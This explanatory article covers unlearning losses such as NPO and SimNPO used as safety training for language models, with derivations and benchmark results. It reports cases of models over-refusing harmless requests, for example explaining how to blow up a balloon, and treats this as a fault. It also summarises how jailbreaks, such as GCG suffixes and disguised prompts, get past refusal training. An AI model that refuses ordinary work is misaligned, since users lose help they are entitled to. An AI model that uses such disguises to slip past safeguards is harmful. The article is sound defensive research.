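# Negative preference optimisation and other unlearning losses as safety training for language models, and the role of retain sets

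## What are machine unlearning and safety training?

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for making a trained model behave as if it had never seen some of its training data. Safety training is the stage of a language model's development in which its makers teach it not to help with harmful requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Unlearning grew out of privacy law, and safety training grew out of the practical needs of chatbots. Since 2023, several research groups have combined the two by taking a loss function (the quantity that training reduces) designed to erase private data and applying it to harmful responses. The best known of these losses is negative preference optimisation (NPO). They all act on the probability that a model gives to a response.

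### How a language model scores a response

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever part of the response already exists, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write text, software picks a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The same procedure can score a response that somebody else wrote. One feeds in the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, reads off the probability of each token that is actually there, and multiplies:

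$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the response and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, its probability is 0.02. Long responses all have minute probabilities, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and flip the sign. The result is the cross-entropy loss:

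$$L(x, y; \theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For the three-token response, this comes to 0.69 + 0.92 + 2.30 = 3.91. The unlikely token accounts for more than half of the total.

Fine-tuning means further training on a small, chosen set of examples. At each step, the training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This makes the example responses more probable. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, moves the weights the opposite way, which makes the responses less probable. Because all responses depend on the same weights, a step taken for one response also changes the probabilities of responses outside the training set, which is why fine-tuning both generalises and does damage.

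### Unlearning as deletion

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their personal data erased. A company can delete a row from a database, but a model trained on that row may have memorised it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, turned the legal demand into a strict definition. A procedure applied to a model trained on a person's data counts as unlearning only if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained without that data. The definition is based on distributions because training is random, and two runs on identical data end with different weights.

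Retraining from scratch without the deleted data meets this standard by construction. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation this takes by splitting the data into separate shards, training one model per shard and retraining only the model whose shard held the deleted item. Developers of large language models cannot easily do the same, so most researchers working on these models approximate retraining by fine-tuning.

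*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced NPO, describes the problem in terms that most later work shares. The *forget set* is the training data that the model should forget, and the *retain set* is the rest. The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. The aim is to fine-tune the original model until it behaves like a *retrained model*, one trained only on the retain set.

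*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on fictional authors. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned a model on all of them. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the rest. Since the authors do not exist, whatever the model knows about them came from this data. A second copy fine-tuned without the chosen authors therefore serves as the retrained model for comparison. The four baseline methods tested all fell well short of this retrained model.

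Keeping the rest intact requires some measure of how far a model has moved from its reference. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Token | Reference probability | New probability | New × ln(new / reference) |
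|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.1682 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1216 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1386 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0920 |

So D(new || reference) is about 0.092 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. It also depends on the order: D(reference || new) for the same numbers is about 0.085, and it grows without limit as the new model's probability for a token approaches zero, if the reference model gives that token some probability. Both directions appear in the unlearning literature. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the one token that the example contains, whereas KL divergence also depends on the probabilities of the alternatives.

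### Refusal training and its weak point

The standard way to make a model safe is to take a set of harmful prompts, pair each with a refusal, and fine-tune the model to make the refusals likely. The loss does not include the harmful answers, so they become less likely only because the refusals take up probability at the start of the response.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how little safety training can change a model. They took 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers attached and computed the KL divergence between a safety-trained model and its base version, which had no safety training, at each token of the answer. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the difference was concentrated in the first few tokens. When they forced the base Llama model to begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share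 of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model can therefore look safe by learning little more than how to open a refusal. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses the same measurement to support a different training method, reporting a divergence that stays high throughout responses to harmful prompts.

If a model's safety rests on the opening words of its response, it depends heavily on whether the prompt triggers a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compares two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. One is worded as a neutral engineering exercise and the other sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 model, which was trained on refusals, answered the first in full and refused the second.

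People who want harmful answers exploit this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise the request. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on refusals to 100 harmful questions. When they asked those questions plainly, the refusal training lowered the rate of harmful answers from 63% to 25%. When they added a string of characters found by GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply, the training lowered the rate only from 83% to 82%. The training set contained no jailbreaks, and a larger and more varied one would presumably have worked better, but nobody can predict every disguise.

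A model that relies on wording can also refuse harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a Llama model on stock refusals with explanations attached, and the model then refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

### Aiming at the response instead

The case for unlearning starts from an observation by Zhang, Yang and colleagues that harmful prompts vary more than the responses they seek. A request for bomb-making instructions can be written as a role-play or a puzzle, or have a meaningless string added to the end, but the answer the attacker wants is much the same each time. The models' internal representations fit this account. Adding a jailbreak to a question moved its representation into a new cluster, away from the plain questions that refusal training had covered, while harmful responses to different questions clustered together. It may therefore be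 easier to make the responses improbable than to recognise all the prompts.

This argument could fail in two ways. The probability of a response depends on the prompt, so lowering it after a plain question does not guarantee that it falls after a disguised one, and only experiments can show whether it does. The argument also assumes that harmful responses resemble each other. Instructions for a pipe bomb are all roughly alike, but a persuasive article full of false history can take countless forms, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that attacks asking for that sort of writing still succeeded.

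OpenAI also shifted the focus of safety training from the prompt to the response, but used a different method. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and receives scores for them. They multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score, so a clearly unsafe response scored zero however helpful it was. Unlearning needs only examples of what the model should not say, and no scoring model.

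The first well-known attempt was *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023). They applied gradient ascent to harmful answers in three small models and used no examples of good answers, which cost more to collect. On harmful prompts held out of training, the rate of harmful output fell from just over 50% to between 1% and 4%. Their fuller method used about 2% of the computing time of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the mainstream technique. However, most of the new outputs were blank space or nonsense. Yao and colleagues openly accepted this, since a model given only bad examples cannot learn what a good response looks like.

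Unlearning for safety lacks the standard used in the original problem, a model retrained without the unwanted data. Retraining was too expensive for Yao and colleagues, so they compared the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts with the original model's instead. Even a model retrained without the offending pages might still produce harmful answers. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that one can remove a particular document from a training set, but not a general pattern such as how to make a toxic molecule, which a model may piece together from many harmless documents. Safety work therefore tests whether harmful responses stop while the model's other behaviour stays close to the reference model's.

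The forget set is also different in safety training. In *TOFU* it is a known slice of the training data. No one could assemble all the harmful text that a model has absorbed, as *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes, so the harmful prompts need not come from the training data. Researchers usually generate the responses. Zhang, Yang and colleagues took 100 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours, and had a Llama model without safety restrictions answer them. Their retain set was 1,000 ordinary conversations. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, picked out the things that harmful requests mention and generated descriptions of them. Such a forget set is a sample from a category, and the method has to generalise to the rest of that category. In privacy work, by contrast,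 forgetting that spreads from one author to the next is a fault.

From here on, "forget set" means the prompt and response pairs that training is meant to make less likely, and "retain set" means the examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Neither set has to come from the original training data.

The model also has to be trained on what to say instead. Making one response less likely does not determine which others become more likely, as the blank outputs of 2023 showed. Later methods combine the unlearning loss with examples of refusals, and so include part of refusal training as one of several components.

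Some researchers think the word "unlearning" is used too broadly. *Position* (2026) argues that making a model refuse, or lowering the likelihood of a particular string, is not unlearning in the original sense. Bogen and colleagues distinguish *removal*, which takes away the influence of training data, from *suppression*, which keeps content out of a model's outputs. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy the most workable use of unlearning, because it concerns identifiable pieces of data. They expect unlearning to be much harder for capabilities that a model can rebuild from harmless knowledge. Others still use the word broadly, and *DualOptim+* (2026) treats safety alignment as a specialised unlearning task. The critics are right about the definition, but suppression might still be enough for a developer who wants harmful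 responses to stop, if experiments show that it lasts.

### How researchers measure the result

The main metric is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, often disguised, that get a harmful response. Another model usually judges whether a response is harmful. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4, while Zhang, Yang and colleagues used a classifier with a reported accuracy of about 94.5%, so gaps of two or three points between methods deserve little weight. The metric also doesn't distinguish a polite refusal from gibberish, because neither is harmful.

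Perplexity on harmful responses shows whether their probabilities have fallen. It is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. For the three-token response above, it is $e^{3.91/3}$, or about 3.7, as though the model had been choosing among 3.7 equally likely tokens at each step. Llama-3.1-8B without unlearning had a perplexity of 1.8 on the harmful responses that Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested, which means it could predict them easily. After unlearning, the figure typically exceeded 10,000. A high value does not prove that harmful output has stopped, because one wording can become very improbable while similar wordings remain likely enough to be generated. In one of the experiments by Yao and colleagues, the loss on the forget set had climbed above 60 after about 200 batches of training, but the model kept giving harmful answers until about 1,000 batches.

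Researchers measure general ability with standard tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene. Small changes in these scores are hard to interpret. When Kim and Kim varied only the form of 256 safety responses in the training data, the MMLU score of a Llama model ranged from 46.5 to 52.3 and that of a Mistral model from 43.6 to 50.9, while HellaSwag scores hardly changed. The form that produced the lowest MMLU score for Llama produced the highest for Mistral.

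*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in wording or touch on sensitive subjects, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The over-refusal rate is the share of the safe prompts that a model declines. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score, but an over-refusal rate of 100%. Because the safe prompts are designed to provoke mistaken refusals, a rate of 20% on XSTest does not mean that a model would refuse a fifth of ordinary questions.

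## How does negative preference optimisation work?

NPO is a corrected version of gradient ascent. It lowers the probability of each unwanted response by updating the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies each update by a weight that shrinks as the response becomes unlikely.

### Why gradient ascent collapses

Gradient ascent takes the ordinary training loss on the forget set and flips its sign. The quantity to minimise is then the average log-probability of the unwanted responses:

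$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}$ means the average over the forget set. The loss can fall without limit because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. It is −4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and −9.2 for a probability of 0.0001.

Gradient ascent can damage a model because its steps don't shrink as the model forgets. A language model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. If an unwanted token has probability $p$, the gradient on its score is proportional to $1 - p$, which is 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.999 at $p = 0.001$. The gradient therefore grows as gradient ascent lowers $p$, whereas in ordinary training $p$ rises and the gradient shrinks. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced NPO, make this point with a simple linear classifier, in which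 an example that the model has already forgotten still produces a gradient of constant size.

Those endless steps also change weights that every other response depends on. When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent alone on TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, the model's general performance soon dropped to zero. Its resemblance to the retrained model briefly improved, then fell too, and its output turned to gibberish. They call this *catastrophic collapse*. On the smallest task, forgetting two authors, the best point to stop training was the sixth gradient step, but the best point differed between tasks and they found no pattern in it.

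Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, measured the damage to performance on other data while a Llama-2-7B model unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors. At each step, they compared the gradient of the unlearning loss with the gradient of the ordinary loss on other data, which shows whether an update improves or worsens performance on that data. The damage was about as large as the forgetting and followed the same course. It was worst between steps 20 and 40 of roughly 60, and the layers nearest the input were affected most.

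Their remedy, weighted gradient ascent, multiplies each token's term in the loss by a power of its current probability, so tokens that are already unlikely contribute little. In their tests, plain gradient ascent could also do more good than harm if they limited the extent of unlearning. The direction of gradient ascent therefore seems acceptable, but it lacks a way to shrink its updates as unlearning proceeds. Weighted gradient ascent does this for each token separately, while NPO does it for the response as a whole.

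### Deriving NPO from DPO

The brake comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train chatbots on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. Call the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. The DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

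Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Each fraction measures how far a response's probability has moved from its original value. The loss depends only on how the two responses change relative to each other, so it falls when the preferred response becomes more likely or the rejected one becomes less likely.

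A forget set contains rejected responses and no preferred ones, so Zhang and colleagues deleted the first term. Write $r$ for the remaining fraction, the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The NPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma(-\beta \log r)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right]$$

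Deleting DPO's preferred-response term is equivalent to assuming a preferred response whose probability never changes. NPO uses a factor of 2 where DPO uses 1, for convenience, so that its first step equals that of gradient ascent.

Unlike the gradient-ascent loss, this one has a floor. It cannot go below zero, and it gets there only as $r$ goes to zero. A floor would not be enough by itself, because no finite set of weights makes $r$ exactly zero and training could chase it forever. What helps is that the slope flattens on the way down. Differentiating the loss gives

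$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[W \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right], \qquad W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

Without $W$, this is the gradient that gradient ascent uses. For any single response, NPO therefore changes the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, and $W$ scales the size of the change. The weight is 1 at the start, when the trained model and the reference model are identical, and it falls towards zero as the response becomes less likely. If another part of training made the response more likely than it was at the start, $W$ would rise above 1, up to a limit of 2.

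### How quickly the push fades

The constant $\beta$ determines how soon $W$ slows the unlearning. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 for the DPO models they compared with NPO on TOFU, and described it as usually the best choice. The table shows $W$ for that value and for 0.5. Its last two columns convert $r$ to the average (geometric) fall in each token's probability, for a short response and a long one.

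| $r$ | $W$ at β = 0.1 | $W$ at β = 0.5 | Fall per token, 20 tokens | Fall per token, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 11% | 1% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.48 | 0.006 | 44% | 6% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.18 | 0.00002 | 68% | 11% |
| $10^{-20}$ | 0.02 | $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 90% | 21% |

Suppose a 200-token response has become ten billion times less likely than before, so $r = 10^{-10}$. At β = 0.1 the push has dropped to about 18% of its original strength, and at β = 0.5 it has practically gone. Yet each token has lost only about 11% of its probability on average, since $(10^{-10})^{1/200} \approx 0.89$. A token that had a probability of 0.9 now has 0.8, so the model would still usually choose it. The push can therefore fade while the probabilities of individual tokens have barely changed.

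A 200-token response can also reach $r = 10^{-10}$ if its first token becomes ten billion times less likely and the other 199 stay as likely as before. The loss is the same as when the fall is spread evenly, because it depends only on the product of the token probability ratios. A low NPO loss therefore doesn't show whether the model has become unlikely to write any part of the response or only unlikely to begin it.

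The fading also slows training. In *UPCORE* (2025), a study of how to select data for unlearning, NPO needed many more passes through the data than gradient ascent before the model's answers stopped matching the forget set.

The developer's choice of $\beta$ sets how soon $W$ falls and slows the unlearning, which happens almost at once when $\beta$ is large and later as $\beta$ gets smaller. At $\beta = 0.001$, even $r = 10^{-10}$ leaves $W$ at 0.99. As $\beta \to 0$, $W$ approaches 1 for every response and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove this, and in a small classification experiment they show that NPO follows a path closer to that of gradient ascent as $\beta$ decreases.

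### How far the model drifts

Zhang and colleagues also proved how quickly the two methods move a model away from its starting point. Their proof is for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts examples into two classes by a weighted sum of their features. It assumes that there are at least as many features as examples, and that the examples in the forget set are nearly orthogonal, so changing the model's score on one hardly affects its scores on the others.

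Let $n$ be the number of examples in the forget set, $\eta$ the step size and $t$ the number of steps, and measure distance by how much the scores on the forget set have changed. Under gradient ascent, this distance stays between two multiples of

$$\frac{\eta\, t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Under NPO, with a step size of at most 1, it grows like

$$\sqrt{n}\,\log\left(\frac{C\,\eta\, t}{n} + 1\right)$$

where $C$ stands for constants that depend on the data, the starting weights and $\beta$. Gradient ascent diverges linearly and NPO only logarithmically.

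The logarithm comes from the weight. Suppose training has already lowered an example's score by $b$. Then $r$ is roughly $e^{-b}$ and $W$ is roughly $2e^{-\beta b}$, so the rate at which the score falls shrinks exponentially as $b$ grows. As a result, $b$ grows like $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + ct)$ after $t$ steps, for some constant $c$. At β = 0.1, reaching $r = 10^{-20}$ takes about ten times as many steps as reaching $10^{-10}$, whereas gradient ascent would need only about twice as many.

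The theorem shows that NPO drifts far more slowly than gradient ascent, so the rest of the model is exposed to less change. But the theorem is limited evidence about collapse, which is damage outside the forget set, because it covers only the forget set. Its near-orthogonality condition also excludes most of the interference between examples that makes unlearning hard in a language model.

The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but the TOFU experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. If $W$ shrank equally for all responses, AdamW would undo part of the shrinkage. Much of the effect of $W$ must therefore come from favouring responses that are still likely over those that are not, and from letting a loss on retained data outweigh the NPO loss as it fades. The measured drift still resembles the theory. *Simplicity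 Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the KL divergence from the original model on TOFU rose roughly logarithmically under NPO and much faster under gradient ascent.

### The 2024 results on TOFU

The first evidence on a real language model came from TOFU, where Zhang and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the 200 authors.

TOFU has two main scores. *Forget quality* compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each question about a forgotten author, the benchmark supplies a paraphrased correct answer and five wrong answers built on the same template. The *truth ratio* is the average probability of the wrong answers divided by the probability of the correct one, with each probability adjusted for length. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether the two models' truth ratios could come from the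 same distribution. Zhang and colleagues counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. *Model utility* combines nine measurements of how well the model answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

When models had to forget 1% of the authors, some of the older methods passed the 0.05 threshold, and three versions of NPO came close to a perfect score. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with a cross-entropy loss on the retain set passed while keeping most of the model's utility. The older methods included gradient ascent with and without retained data, DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, and plain fine-tuning on "I don't know". Models trained to say "I don't know" tended to give that reply to common-sense questions too.

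When the share of data to forget rose to 20% and 30%, only NPO with the retain loss passed. At 50%, its forget quality fell to about 0.001 with the standard settings. With more weight on the retain loss, it passed at both 50% and 90% and kept utility above 0.55.

These were large improvements in 2024, though the scoring was lenient for every method. The main comparison takes each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, and finding that epoch requires a retrained model for comparison. A p-value above 0.05 also means only that the test failed to detect a difference. The task is quite different from safety training, because the facts were new to the model, the answers were short, and a fluent wrong answer counted as success.

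NPO with the retain loss mostly produced fluent wrong answers. When asked about a forgotten author, the model would keep the form of the original answer but change the facts. The NPO loss does not specify a replacement answer, but according to a 2025 analysis by Ren and Sutherland, a single training step that lowers the probability of one response moves that probability mainly to whatever was already likely under the model.

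Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested whether this effect lasts through a whole training run. They trained two small Llama models with NPO on 5% of the TOFU authors and recorded the finished models' answers. They then calculated that an NPO step at each earlier checkpoint they examined would have made those answers more likely. NPO thus moves the model steadily towards particular answers, which are determined by the model's existing tendencies. When asked about an invented novelist, for example, the model gives a plausible but false biography. A developer who wants the model to refuse harmful prompts has no reason to expect that from NPO alone.

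### The criticism behind SimNPO

Fan and colleagues, who include three of the four inventors of NPO, argue that progress should be measured by how likely a response still is. NPO instead measures how far the response's likelihood has fallen from its starting point under the reference model. They call the resulting error *reference model bias*.

A model might give a typical token probability of 0.9 to a 200-token response it has memorised, and 0.3 to one of the same length that it barely knows. When each response reaches $r = 10^{-10}$, the typical probabilities are about 0.80 and 0.27. NPO then gives both responses the same weight, although the model can still recite the first and was unlikely to produce the second even before unlearning.

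An experiment by Fan and colleagues shows the effect clearly. They split the authors to be forgotten into two halves and trained the model on only one, so it memorised those authors and had almost nothing to forget about the others. Then they unlearned both halves together. NPO scored a forget quality of 0.47 on the unfamiliar half and 0.00 on the memorised half.

They also expected NPO to struggle with short responses, but the evidence for this is weaker. NPO scored 0.58 on the shorter half of the responses and 0.81 on the longer half, both far above the 0.05 threshold. Their last criticism is that NPO begins as gradient ascent, because $W$ equals 1 for every response at the start, and can damage the model before $W$ falls enough to slow the ascent. In their runs, most weights were still close to 1 during the first epoch, and the model lost more utility in the early epochs than it did under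 their alternative.

That alternative is SimNPO. It removes the reference model and divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, $|y|$, an idea borrowed from SimPO, a variant of DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets a margin, and the researchers got the best results by leaving it at zero. Let $\bar{p}$ be the typical probability of a token in the response, that is, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$. The gradient weight is then

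$$W' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\bar{p}^{\,\beta}}{1 + \bar{p}^{\,\beta}}$$

This weight depends on the tokens' current probabilities, not their initial ones. SimNPO uses larger values of $\beta$ than NPO, between 1.5 and 3.5 in the search on the 5% task. With $\beta = 2.5$, the second factor is 0.87 when the typical token has a probability of 0.9. It is still 0.73 after the 11% fall that brought NPO's weight close to zero at $\beta = 0.5$. It drops to 0.006 only when the typical probability is 0.1, and by then the model is unlikely to write the response.

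On TOFU, again with Llama-2-7B-chat, Fan and colleagues obtained the following scores. All the methods except plain gradient ascent also trained on retained data.

| Method | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.00 | $2 \times 10^{-16}$ | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | $4 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.56 | $4 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.54 |
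| "I don't know" | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.57 | $3 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

Both methods damaged retained knowledge more than the small drop in combined utility from the original model's 0.62 suggests. On the 5% task, the average probability of correct answers about authors that the model was supposed to remember fell from 0.99 to 0.51 with NPO and to 0.56 with SimNPO. Some output was also unreadable. Models trained with NPO sometimes repeated themselves or inserted stray German words, and models trained with either method answered one question with little more than the word "running" repeated. In the experiment with the memorised half, SimNPO scored 0.70 on each half, which is the strongest evidence that removing the reference model fixed the problem it was meant to fix.

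Results on other benchmarks were less favourable. MUSE tests whether a model can forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. On the books, the score for knowledge that the model should keep fell from 67 to 24 with NPO and to 48 with SimNPO. WMDP, the closest of these benchmarks to safety work, consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Both methods cut accuracy on its biology questions from 65% to 26%, about what guessing would give, but the MMLU score for general knowledge fell from 59% to 44% with NPO and to 48% with SimNPO. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which disrupts the model's internal activations instead of lowering the probabilities of responses, removed less of the hazardous knowledge, leaving biology accuracy at 32%, but kept MMLU at 57%. Fan and colleagues concede that SimNPO still works by driving the model away from its original state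 and that some loss of utility is therefore unavoidable, especially when the target is a capability.

Their argument about length may turn out differently for harmful responses. They derive a rough formula for the number of steps that NPO needs to halve the typical token probability of a response with $|y|$ tokens. It is proportional to

$$\frac{2^{\beta|y|} - 1}{\beta|y|^2}$$

For very small $\beta$ this shrinks as responses get longer, and they conclude that NPO forgets long responses faster. But at β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.17 for 5 tokens, 0.075 for 20 tokens and about 260 for 200 tokens. The trend reverses beyond a few dozen tokens because NPO's updates shrink long before the probabilities of individual tokens have changed much. The formula treats each response in isolation and assumes plain gradient descent, so the figures should not be taken literally. Still, answers to harmful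 requests often run to hundreds of tokens, and NPO may stop too early on those even though it did not on TOFU's short answers. SimNPO avoids the problem in both directions by dividing by length.

### NPO among unlearning methods in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, Wang, Zhou and colleagues described NPO as the recognised state of the art. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) used NPO and RMU as its two standard algorithms.

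In June, *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, testing eight methods on TOFU with 27 tuning attempts for each. SimNPO had the highest overall score at 0.53, while RMU scored 0.52 and NPO only 0.15. The overall score is a harmonic mean of three parts, so a low score on any one of them lowers it sharply.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
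|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

NPO lost on privacy, which here means that an attacker cannot tell whether the forgotten data was ever in the training set. An unnaturally low probability for a passage can reveal that the model was trained on it. That is a serious fault if the goal is to erase a person's data, but a developer who wants to stop harmful responses need not care whether the model looks as if it had never seen them. Without privacy, the harmonic mean of the other two parts of the score is 0.68 for NPO, 0.53 for RMU and 0.48 for SimNPO. Dorna and colleagues themselves warn that a different scoring scheme can produce a very different ranking.

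Work from 2026 mostly treats NPO as a baseline. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) tries to improve on methods including NPO, SimNPO and RMU, and *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) includes NPO and SimNPO in its account of current methods.

In the most detailed recent comparison, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to four models. They measured how much each method changed the sensitivity of the weights to three kinds of text: the target, related material that the model should keep, and general text. On the WMDP benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent, which they class as "globally destructive", changed this sensitivity by 4% for the target, 7% for related material and 15% for general text. NPO changed it by 6%, 12% and 2%.

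NPO's brake protected general text, whose perplexity rose by only about a tenth under NPO but about a thousandfold under gradient ascent. However, NPO disturbed neighbouring knowledge more than its target, although the margins of error were wide, and SimNPO showed almost the same pattern. The unlearning looked more precise in the model's answers than in its weights. Under NPO, accuracy fell by 29% on the hazardous questions and by 16% on related subjects such as virology and computer security, both relative to the original scores. When the target was the Harry Potter books, NPO changed the same measure by 13% for the target and by 0.03% for related text. Ataee and Triantafillou conclude that an unlearning method's precision depends on the model and the knowledge to be removed as well as the loss.

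## How is an unlearning loss turned into safety training?

Developers turn an unlearning loss into safety training by adding two other losses. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) alone makes a harmful response less likely but doesn't specify which response should replace it, so one added loss raises the probability of a refusal. The other keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts unchanged.

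### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so lowering the probability of a harmful response raises the total probability of the others. In a simple example, a model can give only three answers to a dangerous question: a harmful answer, a reworded version of it, and a refusal. Each answer has its own score that training can adjust freely, and gradient ascent acts on the first answer with a step size of 1.

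| | Harmful answer | Reworded version | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After 1 step | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| After 2 steps | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| After 3 steps | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

Each step raises an alternative's score in proportion to its current probability, so the reworded answer gains nearly all the probability that the suppressed response loses. After three steps, the refusal is no more likely than it was at the start. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this shift towards the most likely alternative the *squeezing effect* and derives that it gets stronger as the suppressed response becomes less likely. NPO's weight would slow the steps without changing their direction.

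Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, also found that unlearning can suppress a sentence without removing the fact it states. They used NPO to make a small Llama model unlearn a tenth of the TOFU authors. Before unlearning, the model's answer about one invented novelist was that she wrote in English to reach a global audience. Afterwards, the score for that sentence's probability had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model's answer was still "She mainly writes in English." If the sentence had been an instruction for making a weapon, this change would not have made the model safer. The paper's remedy is to lower the probability of the model's own most confident alternatives along with that of the target. Safety researchers more often train the model to give a specified response instead.

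### When DPO made models less safe

DPO trains on a preferred and a dispreferred response, but its loss measures only the gap between them, which can widen while both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this *likelihood displacement*. It is harmless when the probability moves to an equally good response, but they call it catastrophic when the probability moves to a response with a very different or opposite meaning.

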